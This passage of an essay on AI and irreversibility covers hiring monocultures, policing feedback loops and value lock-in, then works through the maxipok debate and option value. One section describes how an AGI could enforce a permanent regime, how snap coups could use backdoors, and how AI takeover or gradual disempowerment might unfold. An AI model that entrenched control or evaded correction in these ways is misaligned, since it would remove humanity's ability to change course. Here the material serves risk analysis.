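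Semsar and colleagues also describe a field trial that found no significant racial difference in arrests between days when an algorithm chose the areas to patrol and days when human analysts did. The trial did not test the effects of years of feedback. On this evidence, the feedback loop is real but fairly easy to break, since a police chief can order officers to patrol elsewhere, although that would not erase the criminal records people had already acquired.

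### Many employers, few suppliers

When many institutions use the same software, a person it misjudges has fewer places to try. Bommasani, Bana and colleagues (2026) measured this in *Algorithmic Monocultures in Hiring*, using data from pymetrics, a company that assesses job applicants through online games. Between 2018 and 2022, pymetrics scored 3.4 million applicants for 156 employers and advised against about 42% of applications.

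Among people who applied for ten positions, 4% got a negative recommendation for all ten. If the ten decisions had been independent, with the same average rejection rate, only about one person in 6,000 would have been rejected for all of them. The company used hundreds of models, but the models relied on largely the same games, and applicants could not replay those games for 330 days.

Bommasani and colleagues then ran a sample of 939 applicants through 495 of the models. Every applicant passed at least 52. People could therefore get through by applying more widely, but they needed about 25 applications to bring the chance of being rejected every time below 0.1%, compared with 10 if the decisions had been independent.

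The study also found racial disparities that did not show in the company's overall averages. For about one position in ten, the models recommended Black applicants at less than four-fifths the rate of the most successful group, which US regulators treat as a sign of discrimination.

In *Algorithmic Monoculture and its Critics*, Hedden and Raghavan (2026) reply that a shared algorithm does not reduce the number of jobs. If three people apply for two jobs, one person will not get a job, whether the employers use one ranking or two. They add that a shared algorithm may make discrimination easier to detect and remove, because investigators have only one ranking to examine.

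Hedden and Raghavan are right about the number of people who lose, but the objection about permanence is that the same people keep losing. They also accept that a single algorithm tends to favour familiar kinds of candidate over unfamiliar ones. An employer that never hires the unfamiliar kind gets no evidence that it misjudged them, so hiring can develop a feedback loop like the one in policing.

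A shared supplier makes reform easier in one way, because correcting a fault once corrects it for every customer. But outsiders usually can't make the correction or even inspect the system. Bommasani and colleagues needed an agreement with pymetrics to see its data, and their access ended in December 2025. *Auditing Political Alignment in LLM Assistants* (2026) found that two versions of xAI's chatbot Grok differed in which users got answers to political questions. Nobody can repeat the test on the older version, because it is no longer available.

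Customers can become dependent too. An employer that has dismissed its recruiters, or a police department with years of records in one company's format, may find it expensive to switch even when a fairer product exists. This is path dependence rather than lock-in, since a determined customer can still pay to leave. The owner can change the system at any time, which is nearly the reverse of value lock-in, but an injustice can still persist if the owner has no interest in correcting it and nobody else can.

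### Users and models that learn from each other

People also learn from AI systems that learned from people. In *The Lock-in Hypothesis*, Qiu, He and colleagues (2025) propose that this exchange will eventually lead whole populations to settle on false beliefs that contrary evidence can hardly change.

In their mathematical model, a group of people estimate an unknown quantity from imperfect measurements. Each person shares an estimate with an AI, which combines the estimates and reports the result. People treat the report as independent evidence, although it already includes their own views. They therefore count the same evidence twice, and the next report includes their inflated confidence.

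The outcome depends on how much the AI and the people trust each other. Suppose the AI gives each person's stated view a weight of a, where 1 means taking it at face value, and each of n people gives the AI's report a weight of b. If n × a × b is below 1, everyone eventually reaches the truth. If it is above 1, confidence grows exponentially while new evidence arrives at a steady rate, so early errors soon outweigh all later measurements. With 100 people, n × a × b exceeds 1 when both weights are just over 0.1.

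This proves less than it may seem to, because although the group will never settle on exactly the right value above the threshold, its error could be small. Qiu and colleagues also acknowledge that people tend to trust each opinion less as a group grows, and that checking facts can bring a group back towards the truth.

*A Rational Analysis of the Effects of Sycophantic AI* (2026) shows that even a perfectly logical person can double count evidence if a chatbot chooses examples to fit their guess and they take those examples for a fair sample.

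Qiu and colleagues tested their hypothesis in two ways. First, they had 100 copies of a small language model, GPT-4.1 Nano, play people with opinions from an online debating forum, on topics such as whether population decline would benefit the young. Another copy played an expert who summarised everyone's opinions for the group. On all four topics, the group converged near one extreme. Real people may be less deferential, and they have other sources of information.

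The second test used 837,989 real conversations between 167,062 people and versions of ChatGPT over about a year. Qiu and colleagues measured how varied the moral, political and religious ideas in users' messages were. Variety declined over time in conversations with GPT-4 but increased with GPT-3.5 Turbo. As the hypothesis predicts, the trend turned downward on each of the three dates when the site switched to a newer version of the same model. Qiu and colleagues also followed the most active 1% of users individually. For these users, new versions were associated with less variety on all six measures, but only two of the results were statistically significant.

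Qiu and colleagues do not know why the declines happened, and they call their evidence preliminary. People might use a new version of a chatbot for different things. Less varied messages also don't show that anyone believes something false, let alone that they will keep believing it. Experiments that randomly assign people to different chatbots would provide better evidence.

Other research suggests that people can slow such a loop. *LLM Multi-Agent Systems Are Vulnerable to Herding and Runaway Cascades* (2026) describes an experiment in which AI-only groups lost diversity as they revised stories, while groups that included people kept a better balance of diversity and creativity. *ProgressGym* (2024) proposes using historical texts to build AI that allows for moral progress, though its models so far have limited ability to reproduce past changes in values.

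### From accumulated harms to collapse

The philosopher Atoosa Kasirzadeh thinks that enough harms from AI might together end civilisation, even though a single biased patrol or unfair rejection would not. *Two Types of AI Existential Risk* (Kasirzadeh, 2024) contrasts two hypotheses. On the decisive hypothesis, a superintelligence abruptly causes an existential catastrophe. On the accumulative hypothesis, many smaller disruptions weaken society over time, until some event triggers a collapse from which it can't recover.

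Kasirzadeh illustrates the second hypothesis with a story set in 2040. Fake videos and personalised propaganda have made public debate nearly impossible. Governments watch their citizens constantly, automation has eliminated almost 40% of the jobs that existed before 2025, and household devices have given criminals new ways to attack computer networks. Then an AI-driven cyberattack shuts down power grids on three continents. Markets crash. People riot and distrust official information too much to cooperate. Governments are too busy at home to help each other, and regional conflicts grow into larger wars.

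Each problem makes the others worse, so Kasirzadeh thinks researchers who study them one at a time may overlook the danger. She recommends that regulators in different sectors monitor accumulating harms and share their data, while a central body oversees the most advanced AI.

She considers the objection that past civilisations collapsed without humanity dying out or losing the ability to recover. She answers that the modern world is far more interconnected, as COVID-19 showed by disrupting economies everywhere. Interconnection explains why a failure might spread and why there might be no unaffected country left to help, but not why the survivors could never rebuild. Most economies recovered from the pandemic within a few years. For a collapse to become an existential catastrophe, something more would have to happen, such as a war so destructive that too few people survive.

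A weaker and more plausible version of the hypothesis is that accumulated harms could make people less able to deal with any later danger, including a dangerous AI. A treaty to restrict superintelligence would need governments to trust each other's inspections and voters to believe the warnings, and both become less likely as distrust grows. Someone who cares only about extinction therefore has a reason to care about propaganda and surveillance.

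But this reason does not cover every injustice. Kasirzadeh notes that only some social harms could threaten civilisation. If governments ranked harms by how much they contributed to collapse, a tenant wrongly refused a home might come far below a faulty power grid. Buolamwini and Whittaker object to harms like the tenant's because of what they do to the people who suffer them.

### How earlier injustices ended

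People have ended deeply entrenched unjust systems by law. Slavery lasted almost 250 years in what became the United States, with the support of courts, legislatures and much of the economy, until the Thirteenth Amendment abolished it in 1865. South Africa's government introduced apartheid in 1948 and meant it to last, but in 1994 adults of every race voted in a national election.

Abolishing slavery could not bring back the people it had killed. Slave traders forced about 12.5 million Africans onto ships, and nearly two million of them died during the crossing. When Britain abolished slavery in most of its empire in the 1830s, it compensated the slave owners but not the people they had enslaved. Some effects of unjust laws also continue after the laws are repealed. Semsar and colleagues describe Baltimore as still largely segregated, partly because of old policies and partly, according to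 a theory they cite, because mass imprisonment keeps Black residents in poor neighbourhoods.

For someone who lived and died in slavery, the system was permanent. Whether an injustice that ends after 250 years should count as irreversible depends on how one grades irreversibility, but extinction would leave nobody to end the harm or to benefit from its end. To show that AI makes injustice permanent for later generations too, critics need to explain how it would stop people from ending unjust systems, as they ended slavery.

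Unjust systems may become hard to undo because AI hides the injustice. Apartheid's laws were public, and Black South Africans knew why they could not live in certain streets, but someone rejected by ten employers may never learn that one company's software scored all ten applications. Governments can remedy this by requiring companies to let independent researchers examine their systems, though existing laws do this imperfectly. Bommasani and colleagues report that New York City's law on hiring algorithms has had little effect because employers can decide whether it applies to them.

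AI could also weaken the people who resist. Slaveholders and the apartheid government depended on the labour of those they oppressed. Enslaved people fled plantations during the American Civil War, and about 180,000 Black men joined the Union army. Black workers in South Africa went on strike, which put pressure on employers who could not run their mines and factories without them. If machines did nearly all the work, a strike would achieve much less. If machines also did the work of soldiers and police, a regime might no longer need anyone's obedience. That would be a much stronger case of lock-in than biased hiring or policing.

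The software that now screens applicants and directs patrols has no such power, and a court, a legislature or a dissatisfied customer can still get rid of it. Removing it gets harder with delay, as institutions dismiss the staff who used to do the work and more people lose jobs or acquire criminal records. Semsar and colleagues recommend that cities simulate policing software on their own data before relying on it. A city that finds a runaway feedback loop in the simulation can refuse to buy the software, but a city that finds one after ten years of use would also have to review the arrests made in that time.

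## Permanent regimes enforced by AI, and what they do to the focus on extinction

If AI systems replaced a government's soldiers, police and officials, that government might keep the same rules in force indefinitely. Humanity would survive under such a regime but might never be free again. If that can happen, extinction is not the only irreversible outcome. Some philosophers conclude that even people who care above all about the far future should not put all their effort into preventing extinction.

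### How a regime could last

In *AGI and Lock-in*, Lukas Finnveden, Jess Riedel and Carl Shulman set out the basic mechanism by which AI could make a regime permanent. (AGI, or artificial general intelligence, is AI that can do roughly any intellectual work that people can.) William MacAskill summarises and extends their argument in Forethought's *Persistent Path-Dependence* (2025). He imagines a country, company or alliance that has become stronger than all its rivals and wants one constitution to last forever.

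The regime would train an AGI to understand the constitution and aim to enforce it. It would then either let the AGI run the government or build every military and police robot to obey the constitution and consult the AGI in unclear cases. The robots would also watch for anyone building machines that did not obey the constitution. The regime would store copies of the AGI's weights, the numbers that determine how a trained model behaves, in several places so that no single attack could destroy them all.

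An AGI that kept learning might drift from its original goals. To prevent this, the regime would reload the original AGI from storage and use it to check the versions in use. MacAskill compares this to calling up the ghosts of James Madison and Alexander Hamilton to say what the US Constitution means, instead of leaving it to the Supreme Court.

Human institutions can't copy themselves as exactly as AI systems can. If each generation of officials passed on 99% of a regime's aims, only about 37% would remain after a hundred generations, whereas exact copying would lose none. But exact copies also share every flaw, so an attacker who found a way to deceive one could deceive them all, and restoring a backup would restore the flaw.

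The plan also requires the regime to solve alignment well enough for this purpose. People who think nobody can reliably give a superintelligence the intended goals should therefore expect fewer permanent human dictatorships and more AI takeovers. Lock-in would still be possible, because an AGI with its own goals could use the same methods to preserve them.

MacAskill lists other causes of regime change that technology might remove. Dictators die, but Stalin could have gone on ruling if he could have trained an AGI to imitate him and filled the Politburo, the police and the army with copies of it. Children reject their parents' politics, but a regime that could design new minds could give them preferences that suited it. It might then need little surveillance, because nobody would want to rebel. New inventions would stop upsetting the balance of power once people had discovered nearly everything.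 Foreign rivals would not matter if the regime ruled the world, or if defence had become much easier than attack.

A regime would not need all of this at the start. Its leaders could secure power for 10 years, use that time to secure another 20, and use those to secure another 40, a process MacAskill calls "lock-in escape velocity". Ten such steps add up to 10,230 years, but the risk of failure also accumulates. If each step had a 90% chance of success, the regime would complete all ten only 35% of the time and would almost certainly fall eventually. To last forever, it would need a lower risk of failure at each successive step.

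### Seizing power and losing it gradually

Somebody would first have to gain enough power to impose a permanent regime. In a traditional coup, the plotters need many officers and officials, any of whom may refuse to join or warn the government. *AI Behind Closed Doors* (2025) argues that a small group with highly advanced AI could manage without them. An AI company might gain such power without planning to, if a government came to depend on its systems for critical strategic operations. *The three main doctrines on the future of AI* (2025) describes "snap coups" by whoever controls a superintelligence, perhaps through a backdoor (hidden access added by an engineer or hacker). It quotes Tom Davidson, Lukas Finnveden and Rose Hadshar, who imagine millions of superintelligent systems helping a single person seize power.

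A country could also come to dominate the others by being ahead. MacAskill and Fin Moorhouse point out in *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion* (2025) that a small lead widens if growth keeps speeding up. Suppose two economies follow the same path, one three months ahead of the other. If output always doubles in twelve months, the leader stays 1.19 times as large as the follower. If the first doubling takes twelve months and each later one takes half as long as the last, the leader is 1.19 times as large after twelve months, twice as large after 21 months, and almost five times as large about ten weeks later. No economy could keep this up, since output would become infinite after 24 months, but a fivefold advantage might be enough to dominate the others.

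According to *The AI Risk Spectrum* (2025), concentration of power through AI infrastructure will be "nearly impossible to reverse once established". *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?* (2026) sets a higher standard of proof by requiring anyone who predicts permanent disempowerment to explain why the available means of correction would fail. Market dominance is not a good enough explanation, because American courts and regulators broke up Standard Oil in 1911 and AT&T's telephone monopoly in the 1980s. Control of the machines that carry out court orders would be a better one.

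People might also lose control without anyone seizing it. *Gradual Disempowerment* (2025) argues that many small shifts in how societies operate could together amount to an existential catastrophe, even without a sudden leap in technology or a hostile AI. For example, a company might let AI choose its investments because its competitors did, and a ministry might let AI write its budget because the drafts were better. The economy could flourish while people lost their influence over it, whereas Kasirzadeh's accumulating harms end in collapse.

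They would also have to be unable to reverse the decisions. *Policy myopia as a mechanism of gradual disempowerment in Post-AGI governance* (2026), a speculative paper set around 2049, suggests why they might be. Once human institutions had lost enough of their capacity, restoring it would mean paying people to do work that AI already did better, and no rational institution would pay for that. This is plausible for a company under pressure from competitors, but less so for governments, which already pay for army reservists they hope never to need.

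*Why do we need social singularity?* (2026), a critique of such scenarios, observes that they assume uninterrupted progress in AI while people lose influence. In some versions, AI also erodes the economic and political systems that keep society resilient. Anyone proposing those versions needs to explain how chip factories and power grids would keep working well enough for AI to go on improving.

### MacAskill and Assadi against maxipok

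MacAskill and Guive Assadi use the possibility of lock-in to argue against maxipok, Bostrom's rule of maximising the chance of avoiding existential catastrophe. In *Beyond Existential Risk*, published by Forethought in January 2026, they argue that the rule depends on an assumption they call Dichotomy, which is that nearly all futures are either close to worthless or close to some very high value. Under this assumption, people can improve the future substantially only by moving it from the bad group to the good one. But if Dichotomy is false, making a surviving civilisation somewhat better might be worth more than making its survival somewhat more likely.

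They split the value of an action into two parts:

change in expected value = (Px − Pb)Kb + Px(Kx − Kb)

Here x is the action and b is the baseline, in which the person wastes the time or money instead. Px and Pb are the probabilities of avoiding existential catastrophe under x and b. Kx and Kb are the expected values of the future under x and b if no existential catastrophe happens. A future after an existential catastrophe counts as zero. (Px − Pb)Kb is the action's "existential impact", which comes from changing the chance of catastrophe. Px(Kx − Kb) is its "trajectory impact", which comes from changing how good the future is if catastrophe is avoided.

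Suppose terrorists may soon be able to kill everyone with engineered diseases, and governments could prevent it by forming a strong world government. This would lower the risk of extinction this century from 1% to 0%. It would also permanently increase authoritarian control and reduce cultural and moral diversity, making civilisation 5% less valuable at all future times. The probability of survival would rise from 0.99 (Pb) to 1 (Px), while the value of the future given survival would fall from 1 (Kb) to 0.95 (Kx). The existential impact is 0.01 and the trajectory impact is −0.05, so the world government would lower the expected value of the future by 0.04. Under Maxipok, governments should still form it, because a 5% loss is not drastic enough to count as an existential catastrophe.

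MacAskill and Assadi chose these figures to show that the rule can fail, and other figures give other answers.

| Risk of extinction removed | How long the 5% loss lasts | Existential impact | Trajectory impact | Sum |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 1% | The whole future | +0.01 | −0.05 | −0.04 |
| 10% | The whole future | +0.10 | −0.05 | +0.05 |
| 1% | A tenth of the future | +0.01 | −0.005 | +0.005 |

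If the loss is permanent, the world government is worthwhile when it removes a risk of more than 5%. Someone who shares Hubinger's estimate of the risk from AI could therefore accept the whole argument and still choose a somewhat authoritarian government that eliminated that risk. The size of the future doesn't affect this, because setting Kb at 1 only fixes the unit. Thorstad's corrections to Bostrom's figure of 10^16 lives would shrink both terms equally.

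Forethought's *Better Futures* gives a more extreme example. Suppose humanity has a 99% chance of avoiding a near-worthless future, but the future it gets if it succeeds is only 1% as good as it could be. Making that future as good as possible would add 0.99 × 0.99, or about 0.98. Raising the 99% chance to 100% would add 0.01 × 0.01, or 0.0001. The first gain is almost 10,000 times as large, though this doesn't show that anyone knows how to achieve it.

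### Whether good futures converge

Beckstead's *A proposed adjustment to the astronomical waste argument* (2013) had already made a similar case for working on "trajectory changes", or lasting shifts in how the future unfolds. In an email reply that Beckstead printed, Bostrom pointed out that getting permanently stuck in a radically worse state is already an existential catastrophe. He agreed that the concept is less useful if likely futures vary continuously, but gave two reasons to expect them to cluster. Extinction is close to all-or-nothing, and many good enough civilisations might "asymptote to the optimal track", or get ever closer to the best path. He allowed that differences of degree in global values and coordination might lead to differences of degree in the far future. He also teased philosophers for weakening a principle until it amounts only to "do what is best".

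MacAskill and Assadi compare moral convergence to gravity, which pulls in any object that comes close enough to a planet, but they doubt that morality pulls so reliably. An immortal dictator might learn what is good and not care, or might avoid moral arguments for fear of finding them persuasive. Very wealthy people might have little left to want for themselves and spend the rest of their money on moral aims, but those aims could be mistaken, such as building endless temples to a favourite god. Forethought's *Convergence and Compromise* considers a more hopeful route, in which people agree only partly about ethics but trade and compromise with each other.

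Dichotomy could also be true if there were a fairly low limit to how good a future can be. Hardly anyone would give up a future in which a hundred billion people live in freedom and peace on a restored Earth for a 0.1% chance of something better and a 99.9% chance of painless extinction. If such a world is near the limit, most decent futures may be near it too. But MacAskill and Assadi see no similar limit to how bad a future can be, since ten times as many people in agony seems about ten times as bad. With about 10^22 star systems within reach, even a tiny chance of filling them with suffering could then outweigh everything good about survival. Someone who held this view might have to favour extinction, which is the opposite of what maxipok recommends.

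The best use of resources might instead be thousands of times better than any other likely use, making every other future nearly worthless by comparison. Dostoevsky wrote that a few seconds of the bliss he felt with his epilepsy were worth ten years of life. But perceived brightness, loudness and weight grow much more slowly than the physical stimulus, and pleasure may too. MacAskill and Assadi remain agnostic, but note that different groups might divide the resources. If groups that used their share in the best way received a third of the resources, the future would have about a third of its possible value. This weakens Dichotomy most if there are only a few groups. If thousands of groups chose independently, the total value might be close to the average whatever people did now, and surviving until the division would matter most.

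Finally, they argue that nobody knows which of these theories is right, and that averaging a two-cluster forecast with a smoother one gives a forecast that also includes middling futures. Averaging wouldn't help if far more were at stake when Dichotomy is true, but they reply that weighting theories by their stakes leads to fanaticism, because there can always be another theory with higher stakes.

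Cotton-Barratt, in *All of Owen Cotton-Barratt's Comments + Replies*, objects that MacAskill and Assadi attack a stronger rule than Bostrom's. Their version says that, in the decisions with the highest stakes for the far future, any action that is close to the best overall must also be close to the best at reducing existential risk. One counterexample is enough to refute that, but Bostrom offered maxipok as a rule of thumb, which only has to give good answers more often than its rivals. Cotton-Barratt thinks MacAskill and Assadi have not shown that their alternative would do better. Maxipok also has a practical advantage, since rival governments can probably agree not to destroy the world more easily than they can agree on which values to make permanent.

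Cotton-Barratt finds a weaker form of Dichotomy more plausible. He suspects that most things that could permanently steer the future away from the best outcomes would leave it less than 10% as good as it might have been, which would make them existential catastrophes themselves. A permanent loss of only 5% would be unusual. He says this is an intuition, but the weaker form is enough for the rule to be useful most of the time.

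### Whether any regime would last

The case against maxipok also fails if nothing except extinction has lasting effects. Empires have fallen, religions have split and even repressive governments have lost power, so perhaps every regime eventually ends. In *Weak point in “most important century”*, Holden Karnofsky called lock-in one of the weakest parts of his argument that this century could be the most important in history. He described his treatment of it as "pretty hand-wavy" and noted that no in-depth technical report supported it. Finnveden, Riedel and Shulman later gave a fuller account, but nobody can test a prediction about millions of years.

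MacAskill answers that past change doesn't guarantee future change, just as a roulette ball moves unpredictably until it settles in a slot. He expects this century to resolve about a third of the uncertainty over how good the future will be, mostly through events other than extinction or an AI takeover. He and Assadi consider lock-in this century at least as likely as extinction. These estimates, like Hubinger's 10%, are personal judgements.

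Even an AI might not be able to keep a regime unchanged. A rigid government might lose to a rival that could adapt, unless it had no rivals. It would also have to apply words in its constitution, such as "person" and "harm", to situations that nobody foresaw when writing it. Reloading the original AGI would reveal a change in interpretation, but the original might have no clear answer to a question about something that didn't exist when its makers trained it. Distance would also make it harder to keep a regime unchanged as it spread through space, because a message takes more than four years to reach even the nearest star. But MacAskill thinks that if separate groups held different stars, distance could make attacks so hard that each group might keep its own stars indefinitely.

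How long a regime must last to outweigh an extinction risk depends on how long humanity will last. In the world-government case, the 5% loss outweighs the 1% risk only if it continues for more than a fifth of the future. If humanity has a billion years left, that is 200 million years. On Thorstad's assumption of a 20% risk per century, humanity has about four centuries left on average, so eighty years would be enough. North Korea's ruling family has held power for almost that long without AI. People who expect a short future therefore have less reason to dismiss dictatorship as temporary.

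### If machines carry on

Doubts about persistence don't restore the focus on AI, even if they are correct. Someone who thinks that only the end of civilisation has lasting effects should try to keep "human-originating civilization" going, a narrower aim than maxipok. A superintelligence that killed everyone would probably go on running factories and settling space. MacAskill and Assadi argue that human-originating civilisation would then continue even though humans were extinct, presumably because people built the machines that carried it on.

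An AI takeover is a disaster for the far future only if the machines' civilisation would be worse than a human one. That seems likely, especially if the machines were not conscious and nothing could be good or bad for them. But this is a judgement about the quality of a surviving civilisation, which people who doubt persistence say no one can predictably affect. MacAskill sees no good reason to make such a judgement about an AI takeover while refusing to make one about whether the United States or China comes to dominate the world.

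He also doubts that the death of all humans would leave this part of the universe empty. If most other mammals survived, he thinks it more likely than not that another species would eventually develop civilisation. If none did, he thinks there is about an even chance that aliens would settle here. By these guesses, the chance that nobody would replace humanity is at most about 25%. If the replacements were as good as people on average, preventing extinction would be worth about 75% less to the far future than it first appears.

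This matters to someone who bases the value claim on the number of future lives. It matters much less to Gowers, who counts the 8.2 billion deaths, or to Frick, who values humanity for its own sake. Neither would regard a thriving civilisation of machines as compensation for human extinction.

### From today's injustices to permanent ones

This work supports critics of the extinction argument. An unjust political order could become permanent, so irreversibility does not set extinction apart from every injustice. MacAskill and Assadi also count lasting losses that are too small to be existential catastrophes. This helps the critics because few people would say that biased hiring software destroys most of humanity's potential.

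But some injustice could become permanent without today's injustices being part of it, so critics need the further premise that present injustices will shape the values, institutions or distribution of power that later become fixed. *Policy myopia as a mechanism of gradual disempowerment in Post-AGI governance* makes a similar claim, predicting that AI will "petrify" the values people put into governance systems in 2026. As with value-lock, this would happen only if something stopped developers from replacing their models.

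*Position* (2026), a paper on which values AI should learn, offers better support. It draws on economists' findings that institutions and values reinforce each other, and that differences in values can persist long after the institutions that caused them have disappeared. A prejudice could therefore outlast the law or software that spread it and still influence the people who write a constitution for an AGI.

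MacAskill suggests that the framers of the US Constitution may have fixed some liberal values for a very long time, if the United States wins the race to superintelligence and builds those values into lasting institutions. But the same document prevented Congress from banning the slave trade before 1808 and counted enslaved people as three-fifths of a person when allotting seats in Congress. James Madison, who helped draft it, owned slaves. Americans amended the Constitution to abolish slavery only after a civil war. An AGI that enforced the text of 1787 as Madison understood it would have gone on protecting slavery, unless it also respected the amendment procedure and nobody with power over it blocked the amendments.

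The further premise is therefore most plausible for injustices that affect who holds power and who can change the rules. The facial recognition that led police to Angela Lipps could also help a government find its opponents, so limits on its use might protect both innocent suspects and future dissidents. The connection is weaker for a biased hiring program, which may leave some groups poorer and with less political influence, but many other things would have to happen before that became permanent.

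MacAskill and Assadi's formula gives a rough idea of how strong the connection must be. Suppose a reform lowers the chance of a permanent loss of 5% of the future's value by one percentage point. It is worth about 0.01 × 0.05, or 0.0005, the same as reducing the risk of extinction by 0.05 percentage points. MacAskill and Assadi propose that people who take the long view should work on "grand challenges", where decisions could change the expected value of the future by at least 0.001, and this reform would be worth half that. If the regime would destroy half of the future's value, the same reform would be worth 0.005, five times the threshold. Nobody has estimated such an effect for any reform of policing or hiring, and the calculation leaves out what the reform would do for people like Lipps.

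Some measures that MacAskill and Assadi recommend would suit both sides. They want no single country or company to dominate the institutions that govern AGI, and major treaties, particularly on space and the rights of digital minds, to expire unless governments renew them. A city could apply the same rule to police surveillance by ending each contract unless the council votes to renew it.

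## Kinds and degrees of irreversibility, and how they change a decision

A city that lets each surveillance contract expire unless the council renews it takes on some extra work so that it can easily get out. Economists have studied when keeping a way out is worth what one gives up for it, and their reasoning applies to building superintelligence as well as to buying cameras. To use it, one has to know what "irreversible" means, and people use the word in several senses.

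### What the word covers

Some losses are physically impossible to undo. If a fire destroys the only copy of a book, nobody can recover the text from the ashes. People could undo other losses, but only by doing things they will never agree to, such as clearing a whole city to restore the marsh beneath it. New soil replaces eroded soil without help, but this takes centuries. A loss can also be irreversible because the thing was unique. Builders can put up an exact replica of a medieval cathedral, but it won't be the building where people prayed for 800 years. A disaster can also kill everyone who might have repaired the damage, even if the repair would have been easy.

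Manson (2007), in *The Concept of Irreversibility*, distinguishes thermodynamic, medical and economic senses of irreversibility, and asks whether each one only describes a change or also evaluates it. A physicist who calls the mixing of milk and coffee irreversible is only describing it, while a doctor who calls brain damage irreversible usually also implies that a cure would be welcome. Humphrey (2001), in *Three Conceptions of Irreversibility and Environmental Ethics*, also identifies three conceptions and discusses problems with them.

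*The concepts of irreversibility and reversibility in research on anthropogenic environmental changes* (Buhr, Lenzi and colleagues, 2025) reviewed 91 articles that made substantial use of these terms and found that about three quarters did not define them. The paper distinguishes relative irreversibility, where a change lasts too long on some timescale that matters to people, from categorical irreversibility, where reversal is impossible. It gives extinction as an example of the categorical kind. Whether a change is irreversible in the relative sense depends on the timescale chosen. Two influential papers on climate tipping points use a "political" horizon of less than a century and an "ethical" one of at least 1,000 years. A change that takes 300 years to undo is irreversible on the political horizon but not on the ethical one.

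Cole argues in *The reversibility of death* that "irreversible" is ambiguous in medical definitions of death based on the loss of brain function. It could mean that nobody will ever be able to restore that function, or only that no doctor can restore it now.

| Loss | Can anyone undo it? | Time and cost | What is unique | Who is left to respond |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| One death | Not with any known medicine | – | The person | Everyone else, who can punish, compensate relatives and prevent similar deaths |
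| A lost language | Partly, if good records survive | Decades of teaching | Unrecorded words, stories and ways of speaking | Descendants and linguists |
| An entrenched institution | Yes, as with American slavery and apartheid | Decades or centuries, sometimes a war | The lives people spent under it | Surviving victims, reformers and courts |
| An AI-enforced regime | In principle, if somebody could defeat it | Unknown, perhaps millions of years | The futures people would have chosen | Everyone alive, but without the power to act |
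| Human extinction | Not by people | – | Every person, culture and language | No human being |

Some of these losses may be harder to undo physically than extinction. A machine civilisation with stored human genomes might be able to grow new humans. But they would not be the people who died, and no humans would be left to ask the machines to do it.

A loss can also become irreversible before it is complete. *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?* points out that if humans lost the ability to reproduce, they would not yet be extinct. Their extinction might already be unavoidable, but biologists would still be alive to look for a cure.

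### Why irreversibility alone decides nothing

Time runs in one direction, so every event is irreversible in some sense. Sunstein (2008), in *Two Conceptions of Irreversible Environmental Harm*, gives the example of someone who plays tennis instead of working and can never get the afternoon back. Whether an act counts as reversible depends largely on how one describes it. A government can demolish a highway it built in May, but it can't go back and use the land for something else that May.

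Some permanent losses, such as the loss of a wisdom tooth, are too trivial to need a special principle. On one reading, Sunstein says, irreversibility is only an amplifier, which makes a serious harm worse but leaves a trivial one trivial. The Rio Declaration of 1992 calls for precaution against "serious or irreversible damage", which, taken literally, would include the wisdom tooth. A French law of 1995, quoted in Gollier, Jullien and Treich (2000), avoids this by requiring damage to be both "large and irreversible".

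Sunstein thinks irreversibility matters separately from seriousness in two situations. In the first, an act closes off choices while people are still learning, so it makes sense to give something up to keep options open. In the second, the thing lost is so distinctive that nothing could replace it. People who mourn an extinct species of elephant don't think any amount of money or number of tigers would make up for the loss. In *Irreparability as Irreversibility* (2018), he also counts a loss as irreparable if something can be done about it but not enough. The months Angela Lipps spent in jail are a loss of this kind.

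Being irreplaceable doesn't make a thing infinitely valuable. People will pay something to save a species, but not everything they have. *The Concept of the Irreplaceable* observes that everything is unique in some respect, so anyone who appeals to uniqueness has to say which respect matters and why. Irreplaceability is also harder to put into numbers than lost choices are. The Potawatomi's old way of life was irreplaceable, and so is humanity, but a government can't work out from that how much more to spend on protecting one than the other.

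### The value of keeping a choice open

Option value is the worth of keeping a choice open until more is known. Kenneth Arrow and Anthony Fisher brought the idea into environmental economics in 1974 with the example of a redwood forest that a government could preserve or open to logging. If the government preserves the forest this year, it can still allow logging next year, but it can't get the forest back once it has been logged. Arrow and Fisher conclude, in a passage that Sunstein quotes, that the expected benefits of an irreversible decision "should be adjusted to reflect the loss of options it entails". Claude Henry independently described the same "irreversibility effect" that year. He showed that planners who replace uncertain benefits with their averages will choose the irreversible act too often.

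Fisher later set out three conditions for option value: future costs and benefits are uncertain, the uncertainty is likely to shrink with time, and at least one of the choices is irreversible. When all three hold, the reversible choices have this extra value.

Suppose a project can run for ten periods. It has a 90% chance of being good and gaining 10 per period, and a 10% chance of being bad and losing 50 per period. After one period everyone learns which it is, even if the project hasn't started.

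Before anyone knows whether the project is good, each period of it is worth 0.9 × 10 − 0.1 × 50, or 4, on average. If people can stop the project, starting now yields 4 in the first period. They then continue only if it is good, which adds 0.9 × 9 × 10, or 81, for a total of 85. Waiting one period yields only 81, so they should start now.

If nobody can stop the project once it starts, starting now yields 4 in each of ten periods, or 40 in total. Waiting one period still yields 81, because people who learn that the project is bad never start it. If they learn nothing by waiting, they lose one period and get 36 from the remaining nine.

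| | Start now | Wait one period |
| --- | --- | --- |
| People can stop the project | 85 | 81 |
| Nobody can stop it, and waiting shows whether it is good | 40 | 81 |
| Nobody can stop it, and waiting teaches nothing | 40 | 36 |

A planner who forgot about future knowledge would compare 40 for starting now with 36 for waiting, and would start an irreversible project. The planner would be overlooking the option value of 45, which is the difference between waiting with the knowledge (81) and waiting without it (36). Delay reduces the value by 4, so waiting is better by 41 overall.

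Irreversibility does not change the choice if the possible harm is small. If the bad project lost only 5 per period, starting it irrevocably would yield 85, while waiting would still yield 81. Waiting is better only if the loss exceeds 9 per period.

Partial irreversibility also matters. Suppose that once people know the project is bad, they try to stop it at the start of each period. If each attempt has a 50% chance of success, starting now yields about 80, slightly less than waiting. At 10% it yields 57, at 1% it yields 42, and at zero it yields 40. The yield falls smoothly as stopping gets harder, with no sudden drop when stopping becomes impossible.

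The chance of stopping a project tends to fall as it grows. Stephen Breyer, then an appeals court judge, attributed this to a "psychological instinct not to tear down projects once they are built". A government that plans to halt AI development later if the evidence turns bad should therefore not assume that halting will still be as easy.

### Learning by waiting and learning by doing

Waiting is worthwhile only if people learn something from it. Suppose they have a probability q of learning, while they wait, whether the irreversible project is good, and that they otherwise go ahead without knowing. Waiting then yields 36 + 45q, which is better than 40 if q is above about 9%. Even a small chance of learning is therefore enough to justify waiting, but someone who thinks researchers can learn about the dangers of powerful AI only by building it might put q at nearly zero.

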